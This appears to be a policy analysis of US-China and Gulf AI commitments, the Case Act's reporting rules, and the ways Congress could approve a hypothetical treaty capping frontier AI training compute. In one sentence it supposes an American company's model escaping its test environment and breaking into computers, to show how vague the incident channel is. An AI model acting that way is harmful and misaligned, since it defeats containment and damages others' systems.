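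The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House published the official American account on September 25 in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both.

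The American and Chinese versions differ slightly. The American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese one uses "AI" and schedules the exchange "in November", although the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". Negotiators of a binding agreement would have had to settle on one text, or at least on matching texts in two languages.

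Neither version gives much detail about how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. For example, the announcements don't specify whether the US government would have to warn China, or how soon, if an American company's model escaped its test environment and broke into computers there.

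### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a role for humans in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the commitment in three ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and neither country should launch a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

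These are different promises. If a commander orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, the third version allows it because a human launched the operation, but the first version probably does not. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

Trump can carry out any of the three versions by giving orders to the armed forces. He needs no new statute and probably no new money. A later President could withdraw the orders just as easily, also without Congress's approval.

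### Why these commitments need no approval

If the United States breaks a nonbinding commitment, the other government can complain or retaliate, but it has no legal claim. The executive branch therefore treats these commitments as ordinary diplomacy, outside the procedures for treaties and executive agreements. When the State Department reports a nonbinding instrument to Congress, it cites only Article II of the Constitution, which it says lets the President communicate with foreign governments and decide "the form and manner" of doing so. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one appeals court has accepted the President's power to make nonbinding commitments. The case involved promises to foreign companies that were consistent with the President's powers under domestic law.

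Congress can still pass a law that gives it a role, as it did in 2015 for any nuclear agreement with Iran, but it has not done so for AI agreements.

A nonbinding promise can have large effects when the President already has the power to carry it out, as Obama did with the sanctions on Iran. A nonbinding arrangement that the Trump administration made with El Salvador in March 2025, through an exchange of diplomatic notes, had real consequences for the people sent there from the United States for detention.

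The AI commitments to China also rely on powers the President already has. Officials can talk to their Chinese counterparts and share warnings without a new law. An informal promise about what American AI companies may build would be much harder to make, because the President would need legal power over those companies to keep it.

### AI partnerships in the Gulf

The 2025 partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have much larger commercial stakes than the commitments to China. They are worth billions of dollars and are meant to make American companies the main suppliers of chips, cloud services and AI models to both countries. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, say the United States hopes to use the partnerships to keep Chinese suppliers out of important infrastructure, open new markets and bring Gulf money into American AI development.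 They say building safeguards into the data centers could also help the United States influence international rules on AI.

The researchers also found significant gaps in how the governments would oversee the projects. They warned that without effective governance and continued American leverage, the results could be "technically American, but strategically unaligned". Congressional hearings on a proposed agreement might have raised such questions before the companies began to build.

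Congress did not have to approve the partnerships because it had already given the executive branch control over chip exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department decides which chips need a license and for which countries. An American company that wants to sell advanced chips to a data center in Abu Dhabi applies for a license, and Commerce consults other departments before deciding. The administration can therefore keep a promise about chips by approving the applications or relaxing the rules that require them.

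This is a form of advance authorization, but the act authorizes licenses, so officials do not have to show that it also implies a power to make international agreements. Chip exports, unlike reactor exports, do not require an agreement between governments, and Congress has a set period to review large arms sales but not large chip sales.

The executive branch has used its licensing power both to restrict and to allow exports to China. In August 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips if the companies gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. The CSET researchers warned that such arrangements weaken American leverage and normalize transfers of advanced technology with little oversight. Opponents could argue that the payment was a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids, but the companies best placed to sue had accepted the deal.

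By November 2026, China could buy the more powerful H200 under license, though Bessent said it had ordered few. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centers. Congress did not have to vote on any of these changes, though some members have proposed bills that would let it review chip exports.

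### What the executive branch must report

Until 2023, the executive branch did not have to tell Congress about nonbinding commitments. It read the Case Act as covering only binding agreements. Bradley and his colleagues had called this a potentially large loophole, and Congress partly closed it in the 2022 amendments. In its report on the amendments, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that diplomacy needs "accountability to Congress" and, as far as appropriate, openness to the public.

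The amended act covers nonbinding instruments likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. It also covers any nonbinding instrument that the chair or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee writes to the Secretary of State about.

State Department regulations list factors for judging whether an impact is significant. They include how important the instrument is to relations with another country, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. These three factors all seem to apply to the AI commitments to China.

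The rule on letters lets the minority party request a text without the majority's agreement. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to the Secretary of State to request the text of the El Salvador arrangement, and the Secretary included the diplomatic notes in the department's report for May. Democrats, who are in the minority on both committees, could do the same for an AI commitment.

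An agency that concludes a qualifying instrument has 15 days to send it to the State Department. The department must include it in a monthly report to Congress by the end of the following month, and describe any new laws the instrument would require. The department must then publish the text within 120 days after the instrument takes effect, unless an exception applies, such as the one for classified information.

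If the September commitments to China qualify, the State Department should have reported them to Congress by October 31. If they took effect at the summit, the department has until about January 23, 2027, to publish them. But officials could argue that two separate announcements are not an instrument at all.

The November understanding may exist only as a conversation. The Case Act requires officials to write down the substance of an oral agreement that is legally binding, but it has no such rule for nonbinding ones. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might conclude from this that Congress did not mean to require a written record of nonbinding agreements. In that case, a committee could ask for the terms of the human-control pledge and learn that there was no text.

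### The military exception

The act's exception for military and intelligence instruments depends on whose authority officials use, not on the instrument's subject. The State Department reported a multilateral *Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* to Congress and cited the President's diplomatic powers as the authority for it.

Trump's understanding with Xi could fall under the Case Act for the same reason. But if the Defense Department and the Chinese military later agree on the details, their text could be exempt. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. If the Defense Department signs the memorandum under its own authorities, Congress may never receive a copy under the act, even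 if the two militaries use it to deal with an accident involving AI.

This exception covers many commitments. A July 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, cites Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway's finding that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to their lawsuit. In August 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the department could improve internal communication and oversight of its commitments (GAO's *International Agreements* (2026)).

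### Late and incomplete reports

In June, GAO published *International Commitments* (2026), its first audit of the State Department's work under the amended act. According to the audit, the department reported 311 executive agreements and nonbinding instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. It reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Officials concluded one agreement on November 4, 2024, but Congress did not hear of it until the end of March 2025.

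| | Executive agreements | Nonbinding instruments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Published, where the law requires it | 77% | 100% | 86% |
| Published within 120 days, where the law requires it | 38% | 78% | 53% |

GAO estimated the publication figures from a sample of 156 agreements and instruments. Many of the delays occurred because officials waited for signed copies to arrive by mail, needed certified translations or made administrative errors. Some agencies also spent time discussing with the State Department whether an instrument qualified.

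Nonbinding instruments do better than binding agreements on every measure, but this may not show how many the State Department misses, because GAO checked only the instruments that agencies had submitted. An agency normally has to consult the department before concluding a binding agreement, so the department knows the agreement is coming. For nonbinding instruments, the department sends a monthly request, and agencies reply only if they think they have something to report. An agency that overlooks an instrument or decides it is unimportant does not reply.

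GAO recommended asking agencies to confirm periodically that they had submitted everything. The State Department rejected this as unreasonable. It also said it already had the written publication procedures GAO wanted, which GAO disputed. The department accepted the other five recommendations, including one to create a way for its staff to report violations. Congress had required this in 2022, to be done within 270 days, but the department still had no formal policy on it in May 2026.

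The act also requires a detailed description of legal authority, but the department used the same general paragraph about the President's diplomatic powers for the nonbinding instruments in GAO's review, and it had not asked the agencies what authority they relied on. Similarly, it used a standard sentence to say that no instrument was expected to need new laws or regulations. A member of Congress could not tell from these statements whether an official had considered the question.

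Published texts can be hard to find. The State Department publishes the texts and the legal explanations on four web pages, with no way to search them all by country or subject. In April 2026, the material on nonbinding instruments alone came in 54 files, sorted by month. Anyone who wanted a list of American commitments on AI would have had to open them one by one.

A lawsuit may force the State Department to publish more international agreements, and sooner, but it would not give Congress a vote on them. The publisher of Lawfare, a national security website, sued the department for publishing texts late or not at all. On August 31, 2026, a federal judge let the case proceed. Courts often dismiss challenges to foreign policy because the plaintiffs have suffered no injury of their own, but the judge reasoned that the publisher had lost access to information that the law entitles it to see.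 The Cato commentary quotes the publisher's complaint that the missing texts include some on "economic and defense partnerships in the Middle East". That description could cover the Gulf AI partnerships, though it does not name them.

### What members of Congress asked for

Some members wanted the President to go further with China. On September 23, the day Xi's visit began, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump urging him to negotiate a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They wanted the talks to cover how companies develop and test models, how governments monitor them, and how humans control autonomous systems. They also asked for "technological verification" that both sides were complying.

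Earlier that month, House Democrats had circulated a letter in which Representative Yassamin Ansari urged the administration to lead "a coordinated international effort" toward a global framework for AI (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*).

The senators got part of what they asked for. The September announcements created a place to discuss AI risks, and the November understanding addressed human control of military systems. But neither included testing standards or any means of verification.

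In the passages that Cantwell's office released, the senators called for a "formal agreement" but did not ask for Congress to vote on it. Nor did they say whether it should be a treaty, need approval by both houses or rest on the President's authority alone. Markey's bill on the Saudi nuclear agreement and Wyden's on data agreements, by contrast, would require Congress to approve the final terms. The senators may have thought it too early to discuss approval, since there was no draft to approve. They may also have worried that demanding a vote would discourage Trump from negotiating. But a President who is asked only for an agreement has little reason to offer Congress a role in approving it.

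### Should early cooperation be informal?

The executive branch defends nonbinding instruments as flexible. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, the United States said these instruments let governments cooperate "with minimal procedural or other requirements" when they do not need to create legal rights. The incident channel fits this description well. The United States and China do not yet know which AI incidents will worry them most, so a binding text would have to define terms that they may soon want to change. They are also rivals, and if the channel had needed approval as a treaty, 34 senators could have blocked it, including some who objected to China's conduct on unrelated subjects.

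Small informal steps may also make later agreements possible. ABC News quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable". It is reasonable to hope that officials who have used the channel will have a better idea of what a binding agreement should require, but the channel is too new to provide much evidence.

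The Cato commentary, by contrast, argues that reporting is a poor substitute for consent, and that the two-thirds rule for treaties helps keep American commitments limited and meaningful. It also cites Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway's observation that most of the consequential agreements of the last three administrations were nonbinding. If so, a President can make the most important commitments in the form Congress controls least.

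The case for informality is strong for the incident channel, which restricts nobody and which either government can easily abandon. It is weaker for the partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which don't face the difficulty of getting Congress to approve cooperation with a rival. Their results are also harder to reverse. The Commerce Department can refuse licenses for future chips, but it would struggle to recover thousands of chips already running in a foreign data center. Congress might therefore do better to decide which commitments need its approval by how hard they are to undo rather than by whether they are legally binding.

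The commentary proposes two more modest changes. Congress could require some instruments to wait a set period after it receives them before they take effect. That would suit chip partnerships better than an incident channel, which the governments might need at once. Congress could also make funds for carrying out an agreement stop automatically if the State Department reports it late, unless Congress votes to restore them. It has twice imposed similar cutoffs, but they ended as soon as the department sent the text, so officials lost little by being late. Even a stricter cutoff would have almost no effect on the human-control pledge, which costs nothing to carry out.

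## How would an agreement limiting frontier AI fare under each form?

A cap on the computing power that companies may use to train AI would go much further than an incident channel or a pledge about military decisions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have already drafted an agreement with such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop companies from building AI much smarter than humans until they can do it safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end.

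Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, admit that the political will for their plan does not yet exist. But the plan's terms are specific enough to show what Congress could do under each form of approval.

### A hypothetical agreement with China

The agreement below is hypothetical. It combines terms from the two papers with a few inventions.

| Part | Terms | Origin |
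|---|---|---|
| Core | Neither country allows training runs above a strict limit; runs above a lower limit need approval and monitoring | Scher and colleagues |
| Core | Inspectors have continuing access to large data centers, and nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips elsewhere | Scher and colleagues |
| Core | An executive council of the two governments runs the agreement, and both must agree to any change | Scher and colleagues; voting rule invented |
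| Core | The cap stays for five years, while a new joint organization works out conditions for raising it | Finke; length invented |
| Core | Either country can withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice | Finke |
| Technical annex | The two limits, the rules for counting computing power and the list of sites, revised every six months | Limits from Scher and colleagues; the rest invented |
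| Classified protocol | How inspectors work at sensitive sites and how the governments look for hidden chips | Invented |

The strict limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the lower limit is 10²² FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, and developers measure the size of a training run by how many it takes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the strict limit for R1, a model it released in January 2025. The strict limit would therefore stop American companies from training new models even of R1's size, although they could keep running their existing models.

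### Binding private companies

The United States could comply with its 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union by not building more missile launchers, which only the government built. A cap on AI training would mostly restrict private companies. The government would have to forbid companies to train large models, punish those that did, and require companies to admit Chinese inspectors.

No current statute expressly gives the President these powers. Export control law covers chip sales abroad. After the Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs, a general power to "regulate" probably would not authorize a ban on training AI in the United States. Opponents of executive agreements often can't sue, but AI companies could because they would suffer large financial losses. Allowing foreign inspectors onto private property would also raise questions under the Fourth Amendment, which limits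 government searches.

The President would therefore need a new law to carry out the agreement, whichever form it took. That gives Congress leverage it did not have over the Iran nuclear deal, because President Obama could already waive the sanctions. A President could still sign first and ask for the law later, but if Congress refused, the United States would be bound by its agreement with China to a cap it had no legal way to enforce.

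### If Congress authorizes the agreement in advance

A President who wanted to act quickly might cite the old statutes on scientific cooperation as authority for an agreement. Those statutes could perhaps support an exchange of inspection methods, but hardly a ban on training.

A new statute is the more realistic route. In 2027, for example, Congress could pass a law that authorizes the President to conclude agreements limiting AI training and that makes the limits binding on American companies. When they voted, members would know the criteria they had written but not the numerical limit, what China would promise in return, or what the classified protocol would contain. Committees might first see the protocol in a State Department report after the signing.

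The authorizing statute could take years to pass, but the President could then bring an agreement into force on the day it was signed. This fits Scher and colleagues' hope that governments will have measures ready to adopt quickly once leaders decide to act. China would also know that no later vote in Congress could undo the agreement, but without such a vote, American negotiators could not resist a concession by warning that Congress might reject it.

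If Congress did nothing further, the agreement would take effect and officials would revise the annex twice a year. A Congress that opposed the agreement would need two-thirds of each house to repeal the statute over a veto. Congress could object most effectively before passing the statute, when it could still insist on a maximum and a minimum for the cap. Those limits would also help protect the statute in court. In 2025, Justice Kagan warned about laws that affect the whole economy while giving very little guidance, and a law that let the President choose any cap would do both.

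### If Congress votes on the finished text

With later approval, members of Congress would read the core terms and the first annex before voting, and could demand to see the protocol. But they would not know when the cap would end, because the joint organization would not yet have written the conditions for ending it.

Finke leaves this open because companies with money at stake would work to meet the letter of any condition, whether or not AI had become safer. A condition written too early could therefore be a poor measure of the danger. Precedent gives little help, since none of the agreements in Finke's survey, which include the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, sets out particular criteria for ending the whole agreement.

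Past votes suggest that approval could take anywhere from three weeks, as it did for the nuclear agreement with India, to five years, as it did for the trade agreement with Colombia. A long delay could undermine the agreement. Finke estimates that China's best models are about seven months behind American ones, so either government might want different terms by the time Congress voted.

Either house could defeat the agreement by never voting on it, so AI companies that opposed the cap would only have to persuade one house not to vote.

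Later approval would add little delay to an agreement limiting frontier AI. Unlike with many other agreements, the President needs a law on AI training in any case, and Congress could put the approval and the new prohibitions in one bill.

The approving statute would also have to address revisions to the annex. Otherwise, the President would probably claim the power to accept them, arguing that Congress had approved an agreement that provided for them. The Justice Department made a similar argument about the withdrawal clause in the North American Free Trade Agreement.

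### If the agreement takes effect unless Congress objects

Congress would first have to create a review process. If it copied section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, members would see the same text as they would under later approval and have 90 days of continuous session to act. In 2008, recesses would have stretched that period to 149 calendar days.

Unlike a 123 agreement for nuclear cooperation, which permits trade that the law otherwise forbids, a cap on training would forbid something the law now allows. If Congress stayed silent, companies would face a prohibition that no member had voted for in its final form. Congress could write the prohibition into the review statute and have it start when an agreement took effect. The 1890 trade statute worked similarly, imposing duties once the President made a finding. But Congress had set those duties itself, whereas here negotiators would choose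 the cap.

The agreement would go through if Congress did nothing. A hostile Congress could probably force a recorded vote in the Senate, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

Members of Congress could read the classified protocol but not discuss it in public. They would also have no good remedy if it arrived incomplete, as Representative Brad Sherman says the Saudi nuclear agreement did.

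### The annex in practice

If every revision of the annex went through the same procedure as the original agreement, much of a six-month period could pass before each one applied.

Domestic regulation can be even slower. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on frontier AI, would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing power threshold for models the bill covers. The change could not take effect until at least 180 days after the department publishes the final rule.

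| How the United States accepts a revision | Time it might take | Days left before the next revision |
|---|---|---|
| Its representative agrees on the council | 1 day or less | About 181 |
| Congress passes a law as fast as both houses did for India in 2008 | 21 days | 161 |
| Congress passes a law nobody opposes, as for Taiwan in 2023 | 67 days | 115 |
| A 90-day review runs without recesses | 90 days | 92 |
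| A 90-day review runs with the recesses of 2008 | 149 days | 33 |
| An official uses the FRONTIER Act's timetable | At least 180 days | 2 at most |
| Congress delays a disputed law, as for Colombia | About five years | None; about ten more revisions would fall due |

If Congress had to pass a law each time, each house would vote twice a year, and opponents could bargain over every vote. A review like the one in 2008 would leave companies unsure of the rules for more than four-fifths of the year.

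Leaving every revision to the council would create a different problem because, as Finke points out, raising the limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement. If the council could double the cap at each revision, seven revisions over three and a half years could raise it 128-fold, to more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies could then train models a hundred times larger than the one Congress had meant to forbid, even though no single change would have looked like a repeal.

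The council could also loosen the cap without changing the number, by counting less of a model's training toward it. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the annex counted only the original run, a company could stop that run just below the cap and then use as much computing power again on reinforcement learning.

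Officials also need some power to lower the limit quickly. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the same limit much more capable over time, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more dangerous models.

### An approving vote with limited power to update

Congress could vote on the core of the agreement and let officials handle the annex within set bounds. Whether a change needs a vote in Congress would have to depend on how much it matters, not on which document contains it.

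| Proposed change | Who would accept it for the United States | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New inspection schedule or additional site | The executive branch, with a report to Congress | It takes effect |
| Cap stays between one-tenth of and twice the original | The executive branch, after 30 days' notice | It takes effect |
| Cap moves outside that range | Congress, by law | The old cap stays |
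| Counting rule exempts a type of training | Congress, by law | The old rule stays |
| Joint organization's conditions for raising the cap beyond the range | Congress, by law | The cap stays within the range |
| New members or voting rules for the council | Congress, by law | The council stays as it is |

The range applies to the total change since Congress approved the agreement, so a series of doublings could not add up to a change outside it. It would work much like the 1934 trade act's limit on Roosevelt's tariff cuts.

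If a developer found a way to get the same capabilities with a fifth of the computing power, the council could lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP after a month's notice. If the joint organization later decided that companies could safely train at 10²⁵ FLOP, both houses of Congress would have to vote, and the old cap would remain in force in the meantime.

That default favors restriction. If Congress is slow or divided, people will go without useful AI that the joint organization considers safe. Someone who thinks the cap is a mistake would prefer it to expire unless Congress renews it. Congress can't avoid this choice by calling the annex technical, because delay will hurt one side or the other.

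China might also object. Its negotiators would learn exactly how far the American representative could go, and might ask for that limit immediately. They might also want their own legislature to have a matching power to delay. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can respond quickly, but the mixed design in effect adds Congress as another member for the largest decisions.

The row on new council members matters because Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join. If the council then decided by majority vote, foreign governments could change what American companies are allowed to do even if the United States objected. Requiring the American representative's consent for every change would avoid this.

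The delegation would probably survive a constitutional challenge if Congress told officials how to choose a number. Congress could follow the FRONTIER Act, which requires an official to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware.

### Wording the statute

The statute that approves or authorizes the agreement would also have to settle which terms are required and who judges whether the text includes them. A short list of required terms could include equal limits for both countries, access for American inspectors and protection of company secrets. Congress could borrow the rule from section 123 that an agreement lacking a required term needs an approving vote. The State Department now judges the nuclear agreements it negotiates, so Congress might give the job to an agency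 that took no part in the talks.

If the 30-day notice periods are counted in calendar days, they can run out during the August recess, but counting session days can delay an urgent change for months. Congress could combine the two methods, for example by requiring 30 calendar days that include at least ten on which both houses meet. In an emergency, officials could lower the cap at once, but the change would lapse after 90 days unless Congress approved it.

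Any right to force a vote should cover the House as well as the Senate and come early enough to be useful. For a nuclear agreement, a committee can hold a resolution for 45 days of the final 60-day period, which leaves about 15 days for both houses to pass it and override a veto. For a 30-day notice, the committee might get only seven days.

If a **waiver** let the President accept a cap outside the range by reporting that national security required it, the range would have little effect. The 2019 restriction on nuclear cooperation had the same weakness. Congress could instead limit a waiver to one revision and require a law to extend it.

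Congress also has to decide whether the whole agreement should expire or only the power to accept revisions. If the whole agreement expires, Finke warns, developers may spend the final months preparing large training runs, and lobbyists will concentrate on the renewal decision. Congress could instead have only the power to accept revisions expire after three years. If Congress didn't renew it, officials could no longer change the cap, which would stay at its last level.

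**Funding conditions** would give Congress weak control over the cap itself, because the cap costs the government little. Congress could use them to stop American inspections, but that wouldn't help it much, because the United States could no longer check Chinese data centers while American companies would still have to obey the cap. Congress could avoid this by suspending the domestic prohibition whenever American inspections stop, though that might put the United States in breach of the agreement.

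Congress should assume that some terms will be classified, since the two governments would be very unlikely to publish their methods for finding hidden chips. It could give every member access to the protocol and require a public summary. It could also specify that a term has no effect in American law unless the President submitted it before the vote. A company could then challenge an order based on a term that was not submitted in time, whereas Sherman could only complain about a missing page.

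The President might avoid all these rules by issuing a **nonbinding statement**, as with the commitments to China in September. A statute on AI could cover such statements, just as the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act applied to any agreement with Iran, binding or not. It would need a narrower subject, such as arrangements under which the United States restricts training. Otherwise it might also cover the incident channel, which officials may need to change at short notice.

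The agreement also needs a rule for withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because a developer has built a frontier data center in about four months. A longer period would let a country outside the agreement catch up. But a congressional review like the one in 2008 would last 149 days, so the United States could leave before Congress finished its review. To have a say, Congress could prohibit withdrawal unless it passes a new law, or require a vote within, say, 60 days of the notice.

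### How the pending AI bills would change the President's position

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would regulate frontier developers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The bills mainly cover companies in the United States, but they matter for an agreement with China because the President needs a new law on training, which gives Congress one of its best sources of leverage.

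The SAFE AI Act comes closest to supplying that law. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". These inputs include computing power, so the center could probably impose a cap by itself. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for the hypothetical annex to be revised three times. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

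Some State Department lawyers believe that the President can make an international agreement on anything the President can regulate at home. If the SAFE AI Act passed, they could argue that it lets the President promise China a cap without another vote in Congress. Members who supported the bill as domestic safety regulation might find later that they had also authorized an agreement. The argument would be weaker for inspections, because the act would place American evaluators, not Chinese ones, inside companies.

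Congress could settle this with one sentence, either stating that the act authorizes no international limits or requiring a vote on them. There is still time to add it because the bill is a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, asked for comments on an outline in November. Beyer called it a roadmap to safer AI "for the country and the world" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

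The MONITOR Act would help the President less. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But because the approval would cover release rather than training, a company could train a model above the cap and keep it for its own use.

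The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the hypothetical cap. It lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it, so they could not use this power to carry out an agreement with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

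The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, included standards for international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (June 2026). Officials could cite such general language as authority for agreements, as they have done with the statutes on scientific cooperation.

Two other proposals bear on the agreement less directly. In a July statement, more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Representative George Whitesides wrote the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response. According to his office, the bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems develop their successors, and would let federal evaluators ask companies for their internal figures. The council would need such information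 to set a sensible cap, and Congress would need it to judge whether the council had done so.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill Senator Bernie Sanders presented in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI. The President could point to such a law to show China that the United States was serious, but it would fit poorly with Finke's plan to raise the cap in stages. Even if both governments agreed that superintelligence had become safe to build, Congress would still have to repeal the ban.

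The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced by Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips to China much as it reviews large arms sales. This could matter if China asked for chips in return for accepting the cap. The Commerce Department can now license those exports without a vote in Congress. Under Mast's bill, Congress could block them, though it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

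### Choosing the treaty form in advance

Congress could also try to rule out all three forms. In January 2026 Senator John Barrasso and 23 other Republicans introduced the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*, which concerns climate agreements but could serve as a model for AI. Under the bill, any agreement for the United States to join or rejoin an international climate agreement, including the Paris Agreement, "shall be considered a treaty" and must go to the Senate. The same applies to any agreement that sets binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker (*No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*, 2026) lists no action on the bill since its introduction.

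A similar act on AI would let 34 senators defeat the hypothetical agreement, and the House would have no vote on approving it. The House would still have to pass the law on training, so the agreement would need two-thirds of the Senate and then majorities in both houses. If each revision of the annex counted as a new agreement, it would also need 67 Senate votes twice a year.

A President might answer that Congress cannot dictate the form of an agreement, and courts have been unwilling to decide such disputes. The bill's second provision therefore bars the use of federal money to "implement, enforce, or otherwise comply with" a climate agreement that lacks the Senate's consent. Congress has a stronger claim to this power because it controls spending. A similar ban for the AI agreement would stop the government from paying inspectors or prosecuting companies that exceeded the cap.

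The bill doesn't define "international climate agreement", so it is unclear whether a joint statement would count. An AI version would need to specify whether it covered nonbinding texts. Otherwise, the President could announce a cap as a shared intention and argue that there was no agreement to submit. The choice of form also wouldn't be permanent, because a later Congress could approve the agreement by ordinary statute, which would override the earlier law.
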